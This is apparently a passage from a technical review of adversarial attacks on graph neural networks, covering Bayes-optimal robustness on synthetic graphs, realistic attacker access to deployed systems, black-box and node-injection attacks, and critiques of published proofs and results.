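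They used synthetic graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, in which the probabilities for every label, feature and link are known. Each of the 1,000 nodes has an equal chance of belonging to either of two classes. Its 21 features follow a normal distribution around the mean of its class, and $K$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Two nodes are linked with probability $p = 0.63$ percent if they belong to the same class and $q = 0.15$ percent if they don't, which gives a node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. For a new node, the best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, picks the class that is more likely given the features, the links and the labels of the other nodes.

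Its calculation is short. Leaving out a tiny term for missing links, the logarithm of the odds that a node belongs to its original class is

$$\ell = Kz + (n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}})\,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

Here $z$ is the node's distance from the midpoint between the two class means, measured toward its own class, and it averages $K/2$. The other two symbols count the node's links to its own class and to the other class. With the values above, each link to its own class raises $\ell$ by $\ln 4.2 \approx 1.44$, and each link to the other class lowers it by the same amount. A typical node at $K=1$ with three links to its own class and one to the other has $\ell \approx 3.4$, with 0.5 from its features and 2.9 from its links. If an attacker adds two links to the other class, $\ell$ falls to 0.5. A third link lowers it to −0.9, which makes the other class more likely. A model that changes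 its prediction at this point agrees with the best possible classifier.

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to a given number of nodes from the other class and recorded how often the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The values in the table are percentages of test nodes. The first row shows how well the Bayes classifier performs with the features alone.

| | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
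|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| 1 added link | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 added links | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 added links | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node has | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| As many as the node has, plus 2 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row is the budget from the original Nettack experiments. At $K=1$ it is large enough to change the correct answer for almost every node, so a success rate near 100 percent at that budget is weak evidence of defects in the model. One added edge changes the correct answer for at most 9 percent of nodes when $K$ is 1 or more, whereas the published attacks succeeded on 26 to 32 percent of Cora targets with one edge in the 2026 benchmark. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Cora has seven classes and the benchmark's targets are not a random sample,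 but they suggest that most successes with a single edge are real errors and that the share of real errors falls quickly as the budget grows.

Whether such a change counts as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. The Bayes classifier assumes that the links arose in the usual way, which an attacker's links did not. If a criminal befriends twenty honest people and a credit model then classifies him as trustworthy, the model has misclassified him, even if no classifier could have done better with the same data. The ordinary success rate is therefore the right measure for an operator who wants to know the risk, but it exaggerates the fault for a researcher who wants to know whether a GNN is worse than it has to be.

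By the same reasoning, a model is at fault if it keeps its prediction after the correct answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and ordinary tests count it as robustness. Suppose a model withstands five added links but the correct answer changes at the third. Only two of the five changes left the answer intact, so 60 percent of the measured robustness is over-robustness. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's number of links, the share was 30.3 percent under a weak attack that links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4 percent under Nettack. Feeding the known labels of neighbouring nodes into the prediction lowered the first figure to 20.9 percent without reducing accuracy.

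They also prove that, for a newly added node, a model can be robust in this sense without losing accuracy. The Bayes classifier has the highest possible accuracy, and by definition it changes its answer exactly when the correct answer changes. The theorem does not show that a GCN can represent this classifier or that training would find it.

No Bayes classifier is available for real graphs, so over-robustness there is a conjecture. On Cora-ML, a GCN kept its prediction for half of the papers that had only one link, even after the weak attack had made more than ten changes. On the related Cora graph, Zhang and colleagues' MiBTack needed an average of 1.3 well-chosen edge flips per target. Measured robustness depends heavily on which edges the attacker picks. On the synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that discounting over-robustness did not change the ranking of models under strong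 attacks but could change it considerably under weak ones.

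## Evidence on access to working systems

Every attack described so far ran on public or synthetic data, against models that the researchers had trained themselves. To attack a working system, an attacker would have to obtain the weights, the whole graph, the features and the training labels, all of which were supplied in these experiments. The attacker would also need to be able to change any edge, and the graph would have to stay unchanged between the attack and the model's run.

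Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Their organisations generally either let others query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have too many queries and too large a share of the training data. The survey also found that the conditions assumed by all six kinds of attack it studied, including evasion and poisoning, do occur in practice. It covered AI in general and recruited partly through personal contacts, so it is only a rough guide to systems built on graphs.

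### Who could meet each assumption

The judgements in the table cover three kinds of system and are based on how such systems usually work, not on inspection of any particular one. An outsider has no account, a user controls one or more accounts, and an insider works for the company and can read its models and data.

| Assumption | Social network | Payment-fraud detector | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
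| Weights | insider | insider | insider |
| Whole graph | insider; others can collect the public part | insider | insider; others can collect public reviews |
| Features | insider; others see public profiles | insider; users know their own details | insider; anyone can read product descriptions |
| Training labels | insider | insider; users notice when their own payments fail | insider; users know their own clicks and ratings |
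| Power to change any edge | insider who can edit the database; users control only their own links | insider who can edit the database; users can add payments but not erase them | insider who can edit the database; users control only their own ratings |
| Graph that stays put | nobody, while people use the system | nobody | nobody |

The gray-box attacker in the earlier experiments, who has all the training labels but not the weights, fits none of these roles well. At a payment company, someone who can read the confirmed fraud cases is probably an employee, who may also have access to the weights. Keeping the weights secret protects a model less than keeping the data secret, because an attacker with all the data can train a surrogate.

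For attackers who are users or outsiders, the least realistic assumption is that they can change any edge. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker on a social network usually controls a few bot accounts and can hardly take over a celebrity's. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* distinguishes fields with real adversaries, where robustness is a central concern, from fields where it is more theoretical. Users don't fully control even their own links, since adding one may require another person's consent or, if the link is a payment, money.

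Changes to the graph after an attack can undo its effect. In the earlier voting example, a node with three supporting votes and four opposing ones has a score of $(3-4)/(3+4) \approx -0.14$ and gets the wrong label. If two genuine friends add supporting votes before the model runs, the score becomes $(5-4)/(5+4) \approx 0.11$ and the label is correct again. The attacker can allow for this by pushing the margin well below zero, which takes more flips, but can't easily allow for the company retraining the model in the meantime.

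### Documented attacks

There seems to be no public record of a gradient-based attack on a deployed GNN, or of an authorised test of such an attack, including from 2025 and 2026. A thorough search of company reports and security talks might still find one. The lack of records is weak evidence that neither has happened, because a company that finds a vulnerability in its fraud detector has reason not to disclose it, and an operator who notices false links may never learn how the attacker chose them.

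Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks across machine learning. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or computed gradients. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector could not classify confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks.

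That sample leaves out pages the detector confidently accepted, so it would miss the most successful attacks, with or without gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

In the nearest documented case on a social network, groups of accounts lowered a target's reputation in Twitter's recommendation algorithm by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting the target together. This happened in March and April 2023, according to *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The attack used no gradient and, as far as is known, did not involve a GNN. Twitter disputes that this is a vulnerability, since it had deliberately let such signals affect the ranking. According to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE*, the security researcher Federico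 Andres Lois found the weakness by reading Twitter's source code, which had leaked and which the company later published.

In the table's terms, these attackers were users who changed only their own connections to the target. They made up for that limit by using many accounts, and they didn't need gradients to guess that mass blocking would hurt the target. The case also shows that an outsider can gain an insider's knowledge of how a system works, although source code doesn't contain a model's trained weights.

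### Estimating a gradient from the outputs

An attacker who sees only a model's output scores can still find out which links matter by changing one link, querying the model, and recording how far the target's margin moves. Repeating this for every possible link is the exhaustive search described earlier. It takes 2,708 queries per target on Cora and, with a budget of one edge, finds the best flip without access to the weights.

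Wang and colleagues designed their attack to use one query per round. They treat the attack as a bandit problem, in which a player learns only the payoff of the option he has just chosen. Let $\hat s$ be the vector of fractional flips at the target and $L$ the margin loss. The attacker draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, takes a tiny step $\delta$ along it, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{N}{\delta}\,L(\hat s + \delta u)\,u,$$

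where $N$ is the number of nodes. This is the one-point gradient estimate, and the attacker uses it in PGD in place of the true gradient.

With a single variable, $u$ is either +1 or −1. Suppose the loss is $1 + 2s$, the attacker is at $s=0$, and $\delta = 0.1$. The query gives 1.2 when $u=+1$ and 0.8 when $u=-1$, so the estimate is either $+12$ or $-8$. The average is 2, the correct slope, but each estimate is far off and one has the wrong sign. This noise grows with the number of nodes.

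The printed algorithm also has a problem with rounding. Before each query, the attacker rounds $\hat s + \delta u$ to whole edges by keeping only its five largest entries. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to one millionth for node classification. Once the attacker's current solution contains five fractions of about 0.3, a change of a millionth can't affect which five are largest. The loss then no longer depends on $u$, so multiplying it by $u$ gives no information about the slope.

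The steps are also very large. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, the factor multiplying $L\,u$ is about 270,000 on Cora, so each step overwrites the previous solution. As printed, the algorithm tries a nearly random set of five links in each round, though the code used in the experiments may differ.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 correctly classified nodes in each of three citation graphs and averaged the results over 30 runs. With 50 queries and at most five flips per target, the attack made both a GCN and a simplified GCN misclassify more than 80 percent of the targets. An attack by Dai and colleagues that learns by trial and error succeeded on at most 80 percent of targets and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar results.

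Fifty random tries with five links each might also cause many papers with only two or three neighbours to be misclassified. Random changes did worse in the experiments, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the random attacker could keep the best of 50 tries. A comparison that allowed this would show how much the gradient estimate contributes.

### What the regret bound assumes

Wang and colleagues' guarantee, mentioned earlier, is a bound on regret, the attack's total shortfall against the best fixed set of flips $s^*$ over $T$ queries:

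$$\mathbb E\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(s^t)\right] - T\,L(s^*) = O\!\left(\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}\right).$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average shortfall of order $\sqrt N / T^{1/4}$, which goes to zero slowly as the number of queries grows. This $1/T^{1/4}$ rate is worse than the $1/T^{1/2}$ of an older method, although Wang and colleagues incorrectly give their rate as $1/T^{3/4}$ and call it better.

The bound assumes a convex loss. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how much lower the curve can be at any other point. The loss of a GNN is not convex, as the earlier examples with two interacting flips showed. The other assumption, that the loss changes by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation, is much milder.

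Even if both assumptions held, the bound would not explain the measured success. The constant in the proof is at least $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.5$. For 50 queries on Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, the bound on the average shortfall is therefore at least 67, while the loss can vary by no more than 2. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about ten trillion queries.

The proof also has a gap that convexity doesn't repair. Rounding fractions to whole edges can raise the loss in every round, and the paper bounds this increase by

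$$C_L N^{3/4}\sqrt{1+\eta/\delta},$$

where $C_L$ is the constant from the milder assumption and $\eta$ is the step size. For any positive step size, this is at least $C_L N^{3/4}$ per round, so the total grows in proportion to $T$. The proof avoids that by choosing $\eta = R\delta/(N\sqrt T) - \delta$, where $R$ is the radius of the set of permitted perturbations. With a budget of five flips, $R$ is at most $\sqrt5$, which makes $\eta$ negative. A negative step would move the attacker uphill, and the experiments used a positive one. As printed, the argument does not establish the bound even for a convex loss.

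### What a query costs on a live graph

Querying a GNN on a social network takes more steps than querying an image classifier, which needs only one upload. The attacker has to add the links, wait for the model to run on the changed graph, observe the result and then remove the links. If the links are payments, a fraudster can't undo them. Wang and colleagues' budget of five links applies to each tested graph separately, so 50 queries could involve up to 250 different links.

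An attacker may not see a confidence score. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so an attacker can't easily connect it to a particular link. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring confidence scores is a stronger assumption than requiring only labels, and they leave label-only attacks to future work.

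### Attacks through a limited set of nodes

Ma and colleagues also removed the attacker's ability to query the model. Their attacker sees no weights, predictions or labels, and can alter the features of only 1 percent of the nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora. The attacker also can't alter the 10 or 30 percent of nodes with the most links, which represent celebrity accounts. But the attacker does know the whole graph, which few users would.

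The attack replaces part of the gradient with a formula that needs only the graph. Let $M_{ji}$ be the probability that a random walk moves from node $j$ to node $i$ in one step, where the walk may also stay put. For a GNN with $L$ layers that averages over neighbours, Ma and colleagues show that the expected first-order effect of changing node $i$ on the total loss is proportional to

$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}.$$

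The proof assumes that all paths through the network's ReLUs are equally likely to be active and that labels have the same distribution at every node. In a one-layer network, a hub with three neighbours that have no other links has a score of $1/4 + 3\times 1/2 = 1.75$, and each neighbour has a score of $1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75$. Changing the hub's features therefore moves the total loss more than twice as much as changing a neighbour's.

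Picking the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss but caused few additional errors, because these nodes tend to influence the same neighbours. The same mismatch between loss and errors weakened the cross-entropy attacks on edges. Ma and colleagues correct for it by choosing one node at a time. After each choice, they disregard the nodes that it has probably already caused the model to misclassify, and exclude the chosen node's direct neighbours from the next choice.

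The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 40 splits, when the attacker cannot choose the best-connected 10 percent of nodes. JK-Net, a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, has seven layers in this test.

| Nodes changed | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
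| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Most links among those allowed | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| Ma and colleagues' choice | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

The largest loss, 33.5 points on Cora, came from the deeper network, where a change at one node can affect nodes up to seven steps away. Against a two-layer GCN, the attack caused losses of 7 to 10 points and did little better than picking the permitted nodes with the most links. When the top 30 percent of nodes were off limits, the GCN's loss on Cora fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

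These figures depend on more knowledge than the description of the attacker suggests. Ma and colleagues used the victim's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose which 2 percent of the features to change and in which direction. They argue that an attacker would know this from experience with the subject. That is plausible for spam, where some suspicious words are well known, but less so for an anonymous feature in a bank's database. A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), takes the averages from 20 trained GCNs and describes its set-up as more strictly black-box. The original attack also adds the same numbers to the features of every chosen node. When word features are 0 or 1, this can produce values that no real paper has, such as −1 or 2.

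### New nodes and a single query

A user who can't touch other people's links can still open new accounts. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, add new nodes to the graph after training and choose their links from one query, without gradients or a surrogate. They derive the attack for a simplified GCN. If the new nodes have empty features, they work as relays, passing signals from one existing node to another. The change in the outputs is then

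$$S_v S_v^\top X W,$$

where $S_v$ contains the weights of the links between existing and new nodes. For a fixed sum of squared link weights, the change is largest when the links follow the dominant eigenvector of $XW(XW)^\top$, roughly the pattern that most of the nodes' scores have in common. The attacker doesn't know $W$, so he uses the model's output scores instead of $XW$.

The table shows the drop in a simplified GCN's accuracy on Cora, in percentage points. The surrogate-based attack is the strongest of the three that Kohli and Sikdar tested.

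| New nodes, as a share of the graph | Surrogate-based attack | Random link weights | Kohli and Sikdar's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 28.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| 10% | 37.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 |

At 5 percent, even random link weights did more damage than the surrogate-based attack, probably because the budget limits the sum of squared link weights and allows fractional links. Kohli and Sikdar's formula gives 135 new nodes on Cora a budget equal to 625 whole links. Spread evenly over all 365,580 possible links between new and existing nodes, this budget allows a weight of about 0.04 on each. These weights add up to about 15,000, almost three times the number of real links in Cora.

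Friendship links on a social network are either present or absent, so the attack works there only if the system accepts fractional links, such as one with a weight of 0.04, without checking. Kohli and Sikdar present this missing check as the main weakness they exploit and recommend filtering the input. They also describe a version with whole links, but leave improving its performance to future work. Road-traffic models take weighted links as input. On three road-traffic datasets, the attack increased the forecasting error, but a simple rule based on node degree usually increased it more.

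The single query also requires broad access, because it has to return the scores of all nodes. A social network user normally sees, at most, what happens to their own accounts. For tasks with one answer per graph, such as predicting a property of a molecule, the attacker needs the node representations that the model computes internally before merging them. Kohli and Sikdar call this restricted black-box access and suggest that systems built from separate modules may expose such intermediate outputs.

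### The case for white-box tests

Some real attackers could have the model's weights. A company may build its detector on a published model, or an employee may leak the weights. An insider who can edit the database has simpler options than a gradient-based attack, such as changing a label, but one who can only read the weights could pass them to an accomplice with user accounts. An outsider might query the model many times and train a surrogate on the answers. The surrogate would only approximate the original, and the attacker would also need enough of the graph's nodes and links to run it.

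The stronger argument for white-box tests doesn't depend on any of these people. The lowest accuracy that an attack can cause, called $a^*$ earlier, depends only on the model and the set $\mathcal P$ of graphs the attacker can produce. Knowing the weights, features and labels helps the attacker search $\mathcal P$, while accounts, money and database access determine how large $\mathcal P$ is. An attack can therefore be impractical for an outsider and still be a good test. The system's owner already has the weights and the data, and any harmful change the owner finds in $\mathcal P$ is one that an outsider could also make through luck, persistence or a leak.

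Most published experiments make the set of allowed changes, $\mathcal P$, too large, which is a more serious fault in an audit than giving the tester the weights. An owner can correct this and still use gradients by fixing at zero every flip that the imagined attacker couldn't make. For a fraud detector, the owner might allow only new payments from 20 accounts, with a limit on the total sum. This reduces the possible flips from all pairs of nodes to pairs that include one of those accounts, which also saves memory. Several attacks in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues ran out of time or memory on larger graphs.

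An attack with less access to a model can also be a better test of it. EvA, a genetic search that uses only the model's outputs, beat a gradient attack that had the model's true gradients. EvA needs more evaluations than an outsider could run on a live network, but an owner could run them on a copy of the system. An owner who wants the lowest accuracy they can find should therefore run both kinds of attack, with the same limits on which edges each may change.

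Testing the model alone can still give the wrong picture of the risk. Other layers of a system like Facebook's may block a harmful set of links, or may have weaknesses of their own. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues argue for considering the whole system, after evaluating the security of a machine-learning product in large-scale use that they do not identify as a GNN. The money and work an attack requires also matter, but researchers rarely measure them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 3 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own work.
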